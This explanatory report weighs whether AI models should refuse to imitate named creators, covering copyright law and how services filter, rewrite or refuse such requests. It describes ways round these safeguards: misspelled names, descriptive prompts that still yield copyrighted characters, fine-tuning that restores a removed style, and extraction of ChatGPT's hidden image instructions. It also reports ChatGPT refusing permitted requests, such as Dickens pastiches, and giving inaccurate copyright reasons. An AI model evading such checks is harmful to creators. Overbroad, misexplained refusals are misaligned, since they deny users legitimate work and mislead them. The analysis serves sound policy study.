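# Should AI models be required to refuse to imitate identifiable creators? The technical limits and the policy debate

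## What is being imitated, and what copyright covers

Generative AI models turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture, song, video or page of prose. Many prompts ask for something "in the style of" a named illustrator, novelist or film studio, and the model returns something new that looks or reads like that creator's work. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney and found at least one artist's name in about a quarter of them. Some services, including ChatGPT in 2026, decline such requests, and some creators and lawmakers want to require refusal from models trained on copyrighted work.

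Whether requiring AI models to refuse to imitate identifiable creators is a good idea depends a great deal on what the user gets back. A request for a lighthouse in a storm, in the style of a living illustrator, could produce four different things, and copyright covers only some of them.

A request for an illustrator's style can unexpectedly produce a copy of a specific work. If the illustrator once painted a lighthouse and the model reproduces that painting, with the same tower, angle and breaking wave, copyright applies, whatever the user intended. Williams, in *AI and Artists' IP*, asked an image generator called DreamUp for the Brooklyn Bridge in the style of Andy Warhol and got loose, streaky bridges that a viewer might not credit to Warhol. When asked for tomato soup cans in the same style, DreamUp produced images that strongly resembled Warhol's 1962 painting *Campbell's Soup Cans*,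 though the prompt didn't mention Campbell's.

The picture could also contain a character the illustrator invented, standing on the rocks in a pose no one has drawn before. Copyright covers characters too. Courts normally compare one work with another, but *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that in some character cases they compare the new figure with a character who appears across many of the owner's works.

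More often the user gets a new lighthouse with the illustrator's line, palette and light. This is style imitation, which copyright mostly doesn't restrict. In Journal du Net's *Contrefaçon... ou pas ?* (2026), the French lawyer Marc-Olivier Deblanc explained how this applies to Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. He said anyone may use the studio's style but not a specific Ghibli character, and that putting the studio's name on commercial material could mislead the public about where the pictures came from. That last problem falls under trademark law, which in the United States means the Lanham Act, the federal statute against passing off one's goods as somebody else's.

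The fourth possibility is imitating the creator's own voice or face, such as the singer's voice in a song or the illustrator's face in a picture. Copyright covers neither. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* explains that a voice is not an "original work of authorship", and that copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so a soundalike does not infringe it. Protection comes from the right of publicity, a right under state law to control the use of one's identity, and from newer laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a real person's voice or likeness. A fake song can copy a singer's voice, style and melody all at once, in which case several of these laws apply to it.

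### Ideas, expression and similarity

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) traces the American rule to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a bookkeeping method. The Court explained that an author can hold copyright in a book that teaches perspective but gains no exclusive right to draw in perspective, even if nobody had done so before. Congress later wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to any idea, method, process or concept, whatever form the author gives it.

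In 1972, a court said that Picasso might hold copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but that any other artist could still paint three women in the Cubist style as long as they did not substantially copy Picasso's specific expression.

Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* uses grunge to illustrate why copyright doesn't protect style. The grunge bands of the early 1990s shared heavy guitars and intense vocals, and a later band such as Silverchair might have been in legal trouble if Nirvana or Pearl Jam had owned the sound. Copyright would also be a poor way to grant monopolies on technique, because it requires no examination for novelty and lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, whereas a patent requires an examination and lasts twenty years.

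To prove copying, the copyright owner has to show access and substantial similarity, according to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025). Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original. This should rarely be hard to prove when the original was in the model's training data. Courts use several tests for substantial similarity between the two works. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) lists three: breaking the works into elements and comparing those, judging the "total concept and feel" of each work as a whole, and filtering out everything unprotectable before comparing what remains. A common American formulation requires both an objective likeness of features and a likeness that an ordinary person would perceive.

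A jury ultimately decides whether two works are substantially similar, and programmers have no accepted formal definition to write into a filter. Judge Learned Hand, whose 1930 opinion on stage plays still guides how American lawyers draw the line between idea and expression, conceded, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

### Where style shades into protected expression

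"You can't copyright style" is a decent rule of thumb, but it doesn't describe the law accurately. Buccafusco counted the federal opinions on whether style can be copyrighted and found them about evenly split.

The best-known case on the protective side is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg's famous *New Yorker* drawing showed Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world shrunk to almost nothing behind it. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* faced the opposite direction, showed a somewhat different city, and added three of the film's characters. Steinberg won, and the judge wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". But the poster took a good deal besides style. It had the same bird's-eye view over about four detailed city blocks, the same narrow blue wash for a sky, the same red band for a horizon, and similar spiky lettering. The case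 therefore shows that style can count towards infringement, but not that style alone would be enough.

Cases like *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016) went the other way. The artist did not point to a particular painting but argued that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work, including overlapping coloured rays. The court considered these unprotectable concepts and methods. In 2025, a judge hearing authors' claims against Meta also wrote that style is not copyrightable.

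Sobel's *Elements of Style* (2024) makes the strongest argument that AI imitation of style can infringe copyright. Sobel treats style as a combination of expressive choices that are each free for anyone to use but may together amount to protected expression. The test case dates from late 2022, when a Reddit user fine-tuned an image model (trained an existing model a little further) on 32 pictures by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. The resulting images had plainly different compositions from hers but the same overall look. Sobel thinks an even-handed reading of current doctrine could find infringement there, but says this describes the law and does not endorse it. Judges have to break pictures into their elements and also respond to them as wholes, and style is what is most easily lost when a picture is broken into elements.

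Buccafusco objects that copyright attaches to works, and that an artist does not acquire a larger right by producing many similar ones or by becoming famous enough for a judge to recognise their style. The article proposes that a defendant should infringe only by copying both the expressive features and the subject they were applied to. In its example, a painter named Leo borrows an older artist's technique to paint his hometown in Oregon, which she never painted. Leo does not infringe, whether he uses a brush or an AI model. Under that test, fulfilling the lighthouse request would not infringe if the illustrator never drew lighthouses, and the risk of infringement grows as the image gets closer to a scene they did draw.

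Courts are free to ignore the proposal, but it fits the decided cases fairly well. Imitations risk infringing copyright when they copy specific elements as well as the style, such as a composition, a character, or an unusual arrangement of details.

### How a name comes to stand for a style

An image model learns from pictures paired with text, usually captions or descriptions from the web. A text encoder converts the words into numbers, which the model uses as it learns to recover pictures from visual noise. If a name often appears with pictures in a similar style, the numbers for that name come to steer the output towards that style, without anyone having to program in a definition of it. Language models learn authors' styles in a broadly similar way, from text that appears with a name.

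The classic case is Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Within weeks, a site that tracked the model's prompts had recorded his name about 93,000 times, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). The names of Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer. Many good-quality copies of Rutkowski's pictures were online, and an earlier generator had offered his name as a sample prompt. He had also written English descriptions for his uploads, which help people who use screen readers but also gave the scrapers who built the training data a clear link between the words and the paintings. When Rutkowski searched for his name, he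 found pictures labelled with it that he had not made.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data was public, needed to imitate an art style. For two sets of 400 styles each, they counted the training images for every style, generated 1,000 pictures per style, and scored how closely these resembled the originals. The scores jumped at around 112 training images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. A single art expert's ratings of 20 styles agreed closely with the automatic scores. The figures are rough because the method compares different artists within a finished model; retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same artist would cost too much. The image counts also miss aliases. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 images under his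 full name and 15,850 under "Mossa", and the model imitated him well.

The link can also break by accident. After Stability AI released version 2 in November 2022, adding Rutkowski's name to a prompt no longer had much effect. Many users assumed the company had removed him, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this to reporters. The Decoder reported that the company had not selectively removed artists from the training set. Fortune (2022) attributed the change to the way the tool encoded data, and version 2 did use a different text encoder. Verma and colleagues still found imitation in a later release of version 2, with somewhat higher thresholds of 185 and 241 images.

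Su and colleagues tested two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and found that artists' names often had little or no effect even in short prompts, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. They add that describing the style may still work. Even in older models that respond to names, the effect fades as the user adds more detail to the prompt.

### Where a restriction can act

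Most people use a hosted model, which they reach through a website or an app and which runs on the company's computers. The company can intervene at several points between the lighthouse request and the finished picture.

A company that wants to stop its image generator from imitating an illustrator can check only the prompt, for instance against a blocklist of names. If a language model rewrites prompts before they reach the image generator, it can replace the illustrator's name with something broader, such as "loose ink and muted blues". The company can train the model to decline, which leaves it able to imitate the illustrator but makes it usually refuse. It can also alter the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to weaken or erase the connection between the name and the look. And it can check the finished picture with an output filter before the user sees it. These methods can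 be hard to tell apart from the outside. OpenAI described its image model DALL·E 3 as "designed to decline" requests for a living artist's style, but that wording alone did not make clear which methods it used.

A company can use the same machinery to encourage imitation. In a lawsuit that Rutkowski joined in November 2023, artists pointed out that Midjourney had advised users to invoke artists, including Rutkowski, and that its chief executive had boasted of a style dictionary with 4,000 artist names. Williams reports that Midjourney removed the advice two weeks after the first complaint.

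Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The blocklist, prompt rewriter and output filter are separate software, so they stay on the company's servers or the user deletes them. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the model itself, and fine-tuning can undo much of their effect.

Fine-tuning takes very little material. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes more than 11,000 style models made to study how training images influence outputs, most of them tuned on about seven images each. In *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* (2023), Harrison Dupré reported that a user had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to restore Rutkowski's style after it had mostly stopped working, and had shared the resulting LoRA, a small add-on file, online. The user offered to take it down if Rutkowski asked, but that would not have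 stopped someone else from making another.

Leaving art out of a model's initial training data does not prevent it from imitating an artist's style. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained only on photographs. Given a few examples of an artist's work, it imitated the style about as well as leading models trained on vast amounts of art, in both user studies and automatic tests. Restrictions on open-weight models still help somewhat, because many people never change the defaults, but they will not stop someone who has a dozen pictures and wants to imitate the style.

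### What a duty to refuse would add

If the lighthouse picture copies a painting or a protected character, copyright law already applies. Separate rules cover voices and faces. A new duty to refuse would matter mainly when the picture is new but imitates a creator's style.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether that case is a gap in the law. Critics say a rule that protects expression but not style fits badly with machines that can reproduce a style without literal copying, so creators may lose work and have little remedy. Defenders reply that copyright has always been limited on purpose, and that owning a style would mean controlling a wide range of creative work. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the artists' complaints seriously but declined to recommend protection for style under a federal digital replica law. It left room to reconsider if existing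 remedies prove inadequate.

A human imitator looks at pictures, but a developer copies millions of them to train a commercial product, and many artists think that copying should create an obligation. In a later report, quoted by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the Copyright Office accepted that imitation "made possible by its use in training may impact the creator's market" even where no output is substantially similar to a particular work. That effect is relevant to whether the training was lawful, but it does not by itself require a developer to refuse any request.

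Should training a model on copyrighted work create a duty to refuse to imitate the work's creators, beyond the existing ban on infringing copies?

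## How services refuse requests that name a creator

Most services that refuse to imitate creators do so by looking for the creator's name in the prompt. Software can find a name in a request for "a lighthouse in the style of" somebody much more easily than it can judge whether a finished picture looks like that person's work. Large services usually combine several ways of acting on a name, and some also offer the user something with broader traits instead of the imitation.

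### Matching names against a blocklist

A blocklist is the simplest method. The software usually converts the user's prompt to lower case and strips out accents and punctuation, then searches it for any name on the list. If it finds one, the service shows an error message or deletes the name before passing the prompt on. The check takes almost no computing power and produces the same result for the same prompt every time, and an outsider could audit it by reading the list.

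One person can go by many names, and a blocklist may not include them all. A list containing "Gustav Adolf Mossa" but not "Mossa" would miss the name that appeared with most of the painter's training images. It would also miss nicknames, names written in another alphabet, and prompts that identify a creator through a work, such as "by the director of *Spirited Away*". Deliberate misspellings can get through too. When record companies sued the music generator Udio in June 2024, their complaint included a prompt that spelled Mariah Carey's name with a space between every letter.

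A company can loosen the matching to catch these tricks, but this also blocks more innocent prompts. Software that tolerates one wrong letter in "Monet" will also block "money" and "Manet", a different painter. Software that looks for "Cher" anywhere in the text will block "teacher". Even exact matching can block innocent prompts, because Queen, Prince and Kiss are also ordinary words and many illustrators share a name with someone else.

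Newer systems check requests with a model that can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish, for example, the musician Prince from a prince. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes using classifiers, models trained to sort requests into allowed and disallowed, before a request reaches the generator. By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) described this step as a policy check by a large language model.

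These checks still miss some violations because they examine only the request. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts written to produce sexual, violent and other banned pictures. Of the 685 resulting images that broke its rules, the prompt check flagged 77% and a check on the image itself flagged 87%. A check for artists' styles could do better or worse. An artist's name is easier to spot than a veiled request for violence, but deciding whether the rule covers the artist may require knowing who they are and whether they are alive.

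### Instructions the user does not see

The company running a chatbot places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the conversation. The model processes these instructions together with the user's message.

In late 2023, users got ChatGPT to print the instructions it followed when writing prompts for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. These barred it from creating images in the style of artists, creative professionals or studios whose latest work dated from after 1912. The instructions listed Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples of names to avoid, and Van Gogh and Goya as names it could use. If a user named an artist from after the cut-off, ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives that captured the style, then add an artistic movement or era and the artist's main medium. A request for a harbour in the style of Picasso might therefore reach DALL·E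 3 as a request for a fragmented, angular, bold Cubist harbour in oils.

This design didn't need a list because ChatGPT relied on what it had learned in training about who the artist was and when they last produced work. The rule could therefore cover artists nobody at OpenAI had thought of. But ChatGPT had to get the date right, which is much harder for a little-known illustrator than for Picasso. Models also don't always follow their instructions, and users can sometimes persuade them to make an exception.

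Instructions like these are part of the app, not the model. Developers can also use the model through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. They normally write their own system prompt, which doesn't include the app's rules about artists. Someone who tests the ChatGPT app therefore can't assume the same model will refuse the same requests in another company's product.

### Training the model to decline

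A developer can also fine-tune the model to refuse, either by training it on many requests paired with the desired responses or by giving higher scores to responses that follow the policy. The model then tends to decline similar requests, including ones that misspell the name or name a creator who wasn't in the examples. This tendency is in the model's weights, so it carries over to the API. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that followed DALL·E 3, lists refusals by the chat model as the first safeguard in both ChatGPT and the API, followed by separate checks on the prompt and the image.

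The model has to generalise from its examples, though, and it often refuses requests that the rules permit. OpenAI measured this by rerunning thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round its rules. With only the separate checks switched on, the system produced forbidden content in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut forbidden content to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals to 14.4%. On prompts that reflected everyday use, wrong refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%. These figures cover all of OpenAI's content rules, so they don't establish how often the model wrongly refuses requests for an artist's style. They do suggest that wrong refusals mostly affect people whose requests are close to what the rules forbid, which includes anyone who names an artist in a prompt.

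Trained refusals can also come with a wrong explanation. The model generates its stated reason the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so a refusal that cites copyright is poor evidence of the company's policy. This has confused reporting on OpenAI's rules at least twice.

### OpenAI's changing line for images

OpenAI's hidden instructions for DALL·E 3 were much stricter than its public rules. The system card it published in 2023 described refusing requests for the style of a living artist and blocking a list of living artists' names. The hidden instructions excluded the style of any artist whose latest work was created after 1912. That covered Kahlo, who died in 1954, and Picasso, who died in 1973, both of whom a rule about living artists would have allowed. The cut-off was also well within the public domain, since by the end of 2023 US copyright had expired on works published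 before 1928.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025 with the rule against imitating living artists. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, traced the rule's wording to the DALL·E 3 system card. OpenAI called the rule a "conservative approach" while it learned how creative people used the tool. Users could upload a photograph and ask ChatGPT to redraw it, and within days social media was full of family snapshots in the style of Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style one. Then some users got messages that ChatGPT could not use the style because of copyright, and several outlets reported that OpenAI had stopped the trend.

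The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes tests in which some requests for Ghibli-style pictures triggered a warning and others went through. The site suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's behaviour and not from an intentional restriction. OpenAI then explained that it blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but did "permit broader studio styles". The company wanted to leave room for creative fan work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

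The distinction between an individual artist's style and a studio's is hard to justify from the images alone. Hayao Miyazaki co-founded Ghibli, directed many of its best-known films, and was 84 when the trend began. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT should refuse to imitate Miyazaki's style but agree to imitate his studio's, even if both requests would produce the same image. OpenAI could reply that no single person has a claim to a look that many people created. But the people who drew Ghibli's films are individual artists too, many of them living, and the rule gives them less protection than an illustrator who works alone.

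The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not cover artists' styles, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still refuses to generate images in the style of a living artist.

### ChatGPT stops imitating authors

For years OpenAI had no comparable rule for prose. When it announced the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, the guide included a rule headed "Respect creators and their rights". But the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the examples under that rule concerned song lyrics and the text of a paywalled article. Both involve copying particular words. The version in force in the summer of 2026 also had no written rule against imitating an author's style, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026).

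On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of how five chatbots handled requests for named authors' styles. When asked to imitate a living author, ChatGPT and Perplexity refused and offered something broader. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot wrote the imitation but added caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini wrote it without caveats. ChatGPT still imitated dead authors, including some who had died recently, while Perplexity refused to imitate them too (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*).

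The audit covered only 35 responses, about seven per chatbot, which is too few to measure how reliably any of them refused. It does show that companies with broadly similar models made different choices. As The Next Web points out, all five models could do the task, so policy explains the difference better than ability does.

ChatGPT's behaviour had changed by 27 July. When Ars Technica asked it for fiction in the style of Stephen King, J.K. Rowling, Amy Tan, Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens, it refused all five. Other outlets then ran their own tests. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reports that ChatGPT turned down a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie because her "works are still under copyright". Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026) reports refusals for two Polish writers, the fantasy novelist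 Andrzej Sapkowski and the poet Czesław Miłosz. Hajdari's *Copyright win* reports that ChatGPT also refused Fast Company's request for John Steinbeck's style. Keverenge asked ChatGPT to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* and found that it would not copy King's style but would copy Shakespeare's or Christopher Marlowe's.

The Next Web inferred from ChatGPT's reason for refusing to imitate Agatha Christie that OpenAI had extended its restriction from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. Sorting the results by the author's date of death is a way to check this inference.

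| Author | Died | ChatGPT's response | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, Rowling, Tan | Living | Refused | Ars Technica |
| Sapkowski | Living | Refused | Spider's Web |
| Miłosz | 2004 | Refused | Spider's Web |
| Christie | 1976 | Refused | Engadget |
| Steinbeck | 1968 | Refused | Fast Company |
| Hemingway | 1961 | Refused | Ars Technica |
| Dickens | 1870 | Refused | Ars Technica |
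| Shakespeare | 1616 | Complied | Keverenge |
| Marlowe | 1593 | Complied | Keverenge |

The refusal of the Dickens request doesn't fit a rule based on copyright term, because copyright in his novels expired generations ago. A cut-off date somewhere between Shakespeare and Dickens would fit every row of the table, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to choose one.

A copyright-term rule would also be awkward to apply, because an author's books can leave copyright at different times. For books published before 1978, American copyright generally lasts 95 years from publication. Anyone in the United States has been free to copy Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* (1926) since 2022, but *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) remains protected until the end of 2047. Christie's early mysteries are also free to copy in the United States, while Britain protects all of her books until the end of 2046. ChatGPT's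 answer to Engadget was therefore only partly true of Christie's books, and it was a poor reason for refusing, since copyright mostly doesn't cover style.

It seems more likely that OpenAI trained or instructed ChatGPT not to imitate recognisable authors too closely, and that ChatGPT overgeneralises this to Dickens and cites copyright when that sounds plausible. Chance may also have played a part, since the reports give only one result for most authors and ChatGPT's answers to the same request can vary, as they did with Ghibli. Keverenge's task also differed, because it involved rewriting the *Odyssey* rather than writing a new story. Repeating one prompt twenty times for each of fifty authors, with a range of death dates, would settle most of this with little effort.

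Whatever the cause, refusing to imitate Dickens hinders users with no visible benefit. A teacher who wants to show a class how Dickens might have described a modern city can't get a sample passage, and the refusal protects no living author or copyright owner.

Reporters linked the change to the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI and to the $1.5 billion that its rival Anthropic had to pay authors over pirated books. Their guess is reasonable, but OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment. The dated tests all come from the last week of July 2026. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour within about two weeks that month without announcing it, and could have changed it again since.

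### What a redirect gives the user

The conversation continued after every July refusal. ChatGPT declined to write like King and offered "atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread" instead. After refusing to imitate Steinbeck, it immediately wrote an unrequested 750-word story about the Depression, based on qualities such as "stark naturalism" and "economic hardship".

Accounts differ on whether this withholds the style. Engadget thought the Christie refusal looked like a disclaimer, "not a hard no", because ChatGPT then supplied the qualities she is known for. In Keverenge's test, ChatGPT described its own substitute as capturing "the hallmarks of his style", which is close to what it had just declined to do. But Spider's Web found the Polish substitutes far from either author's real style, and Hajdari reports that early results often read flatter than the originals, with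 short paragraphs and little flow.

These are impressions, and ChatGPT's earlier imitations of Hemingway may have been flat too. A fair test would be to give readers who know the authors unlabeled stories that ChatGPT wrote before and after the change, and ask them to match each story to the author it imitates. If the readers did equally well with both sets, the redirect would be little more than a change of wording.

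Redirects can substantially reduce violations when the developer can define what it wants to avoid. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one. In tests with prompts designed to break the rules, 22% of the ordinary mode's images were violations before any filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. Those rules covered categories such as sexual and violent content. With an author's style, it is much less clear what an acceptable version would leave out. Stephen King's small-town settings and creeping dread belong to the horror genre as much as to him, but a story with enough of his habits will start to sound like his work.

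Redirects also differ in whether the user knows about them. In July 2026, ChatGPT told users when it was refusing. The hidden DALL·E 3 instructions had ChatGPT replace the artist's name with adjectives, and a user who didn't look at the rewritten prompt could easily conclude that the generator was bad at imitating Picasso. An open redirect at least lets the user object or try another service, and lets the artist see that the rule is working.

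### Rules at other services

Music generators restricted the use of artists' names in prompts early, perhaps because record companies own valuable catalogues and sue readily. When Udio launched in April 2024, it replaced an artist's name in a prompt with descriptive tags and told the user it had done so. Its rival Suno rejected prompts that named artists. The Mariah Carey prompt in the complaint against Udio shows that such restrictions could be easy to get round.

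With licensing, a service can replace its list of blocked names with a list of permitted ones. Under Warner Music's November 2025 agreement with Suno, Warner's artists can choose whether Suno's users may generate music with their names and voices. The service can then refuse any name not on the list by default, so artists who do nothing stay protected.

When DeviantArt, an online gallery where artists post their work, launched its image generator DreamUp in November 2022, it let artists fill out a form to have their names blocked in prompts. This respects the wishes of artists who enjoy or don't mind being imitated, and the company doesn't have to guess who would object. But if artists never hear about the form, their names remain usable in prompts.

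Adobe Stock, which sells pictures that contributors upload, makes the contributors responsible. Its rules for AI-generated pictures forbid prompts that contain other artists' names or are otherwise intended to copy another artist. As written, this is broader than a blocklist, because it covers a contributor who describes an artist's style without giving the name. However, contributors can use any tool to make their pictures, and Adobe doesn't see their prompts. It can check titles and keywords for names, but it mostly has to trust contributors about the prompts. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, similarly urges members in its guidance not to use AI to mimic other writers' distinctive styles.

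### Who gets onto the list

When a company compiles its own blocklist, famous people are the easiest to remember and the most likely to sue, but imitation does not necessarily hurt them most. The artists most at risk of being left out have a few hundred or a few thousand pictures online, enough for a model to imitate them by name, but the person writing the list may never have heard of them. An illustrator with 50 pictures in the training data, well below the thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated, may not need a blocklist, because using their name in a prompt has little effect. An illustrator with 50,000 is probably famous enough for the company to think of.

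Companies could find more names to block. A list like Midjourney's style dictionary, which was compiled to encourage imitation, could equally be used to prevent it. A developer could also search its training captions for names that appear often and test which of them change the output. This would find many artists who are neither famous nor obscure, although someone would still have to work out which names belong to the same person.

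Relying on artists to request blocks avoids the guesswork but creates a lot of paperwork. An illustrator would have to register with every service and list every alias. Each service would need to check that the request came from the person named, or anyone could block a competitor's name. It would also have to decide what to do when two artists share a name and only one wants it blocked.

A rule that covers only living artists stops applying as soon as an artist dies. The Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022, and within days a developer had released an image model tuned to his drawings. His family and admirers had as much reason to object as they would have had while he was alive, but such a rule would not have covered him. Extending the rule for some years after death would help his heirs, but it would also mean refusing more requests from students, parodists and fans.

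A model trained to refuse doesn't need a list of names, and its refusals can cover creators well outside the English-speaking world, as the Polish tests show. But it is then very hard for anyone outside the company to tell which requests the model will refuse. A novelist can type their own name into ChatGPT and find that it refuses today, but they won't learn whether it will refuse tomorrow or through the API. Publishing a blocklist would solve that problem, but people could then use the list to find names worth trying in unrestricted models.

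Name rules are also based on the assumption that the user supplies the name, but sometimes the company does. The historian Beers describes a class action filed in March 2026 over Grammarly's "Expert Review", a tool that offered feedback in the voices of particular writers. After a refusal, a user can often leave out the name and describe the author's style instead, which Hajdari notes might still get the imitation from ChatGPT.

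## Requests that describe a creator without naming them

A check for names can't catch a prompt that names no one. A user can describe an illustrator's line and palette, list a character's clothes, or upload a picture and ask for another like it. Some people do this to avoid a refusal. Others have no particular creator in mind but still get a famous character.

### How ordinary words lead to a famous character

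*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that most image generators responded to the words "videogame, plumber" with a picture of Nintendo's Mario.

The likely reason is the captions that image models learn from. Captions that mention Mario often mention plumbers and video games too, so the model learns to associate those words with the same pictures as his name. Hardly any other video game stars a plumber, so Mario is the most likely picture when a prompt combines the two. Deleting "Mario" from the prompt doesn't remove this association, because it is in the model's weights.

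Luxi He and colleagues measured how much naming a character affects whether an image model generates it, using 50 characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Their main tests used Playground v2.5, an open-weight model. When the prompt was just the character's name, about 30 of the 50 characters appeared. When the prompt was instead a description of the character's appearance, written by GPT-4 in about 60 words without the name, 24 still appeared.

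Five well-chosen keywords produced nearly as many characters as a full description. The researchers used GPT-4 to suggest 50 keywords for each character, then ranked them in several ways. The five came from the ranking that generally worked best, which was based on how often each keyword appeared with the character's name in LAION, a huge public collection of web images and their captions. Keywords ranked using text-only collections mostly did worse, which supports the idea that image models learn to link keywords to characters from captions.

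By contrast, changing a single letter of each name left only 8 of the 50 characters recognisable. On this model, misspelling a name made characters unrecognisable more often than replacing it with a good description.

The same thing happened with a commercial service. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters, but it accepted some of the 60-word descriptions and produced close likenesses.

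This can happen even when nobody is trying to copy Mario. A plumbing firm that wants a retro gaming poster could easily type similar words, though it would recognise the result. If the character were less famous, the firm might print the poster without realising that it shows somebody else's property. A filter for signs of bad intent would not help, because the firm has none.

### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from the character

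A service can rewrite a request instead of refusing it. To test this, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 a version of DALL·E 3's hidden instructions, adjusted to stress copyright. The instructions told it to turn any request for a copyrighted character into a detailed description of a different one. Across the 50 requests that named a character, this cut the number of copyrighted characters that appeared from about 30 to about 14.

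The rewritten prompt for Mario shows why the method didn't work better. GPT-4 replaced the name with a good description of him, as a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. On average, the rewrites that failed contained more of the words that often accompany the character's name in captions.

The researchers got better results by adding a negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid. At each step of turning noise into a picture, the model makes one prediction from the user's prompt and another from the negative prompt, then moves the picture towards the first and away from the second. The most effective negative prompts contained the character's name and up to ten associated keywords. Used alone, these prompts only cut the count from 30 to about 21, probably because the user's prompt still contained the name. Combined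 with rewriting the user's prompt, they cut it to about 4.

The pictures still showed roughly what users had asked for. A separate model estimated how likely each picture was to show the right general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The average score rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81, whereas scrambling three letters of each name had cut it to 0.33. The combination also worked well on three other image models, but less well on a video model, where about 11 of the 50 characters still appeared.

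All of these results come from prompts that contained the name. He and colleagues also tested negative prompts with 60-word descriptions. These descriptions produced about 21 characters in this round of tests, and adding the character's name to the negative prompt cut that to about 10.

The fix also requires the service to know which character to avoid. That is trivial when the prompt says "Mario", but when the prompt only describes the character, the service has to identify it. The researchers asked a language model whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts resembled any copyrighted character. It caught 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary prompts.

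Those figures are less reassuring for a real service, where ordinary prompts far outnumber descriptions of characters. If one prompt in 100 described a character, nearly four out of five flags would be wrong. A service that refused every flagged prompt would turn away many people needlessly. Mistaken flags matter much less if the service steers the image instead, because the user would probably not notice if it added "Mario" to the negative prompt for a picture that was never going to contain him.

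### What image services refused in March 2026

The best recent evidence is a benchmark that Sony AI, Sony's research company, published in July 2026. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image models in March 2026, 11 proprietary and three open-weight. The benchmark covers 201 characters, celebrities and company logos, with nine prompts for each, or 1,809 in total. Three of the nine include the name, and the other six describe the subject in sentences or keywords, without the name or any known alias. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged whether each result contained anything recognisable.

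Refusal rates ranged from about 1% of all prompts for Stability AI's hosted models to 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. The open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused no prompts. The three strictest services, Titan, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image, each refused about 80% of named requests, and most of the named requests they accepted were for logos.

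On average, the 14 models refused only 7–8% of descriptive requests, a far lower rate than for named requests. Descriptive requests produced recognisable content 27–28% of the time, compared with about half the time for named requests. Excluding the three open-weight models would raise the average refusal rate for descriptions to about 9% or 10%, which is still low.

The results for descriptions varied greatly with the subject. These are the averages for descriptions of about 60 words:

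| Subject | Refused | Produced recognisable content |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% |
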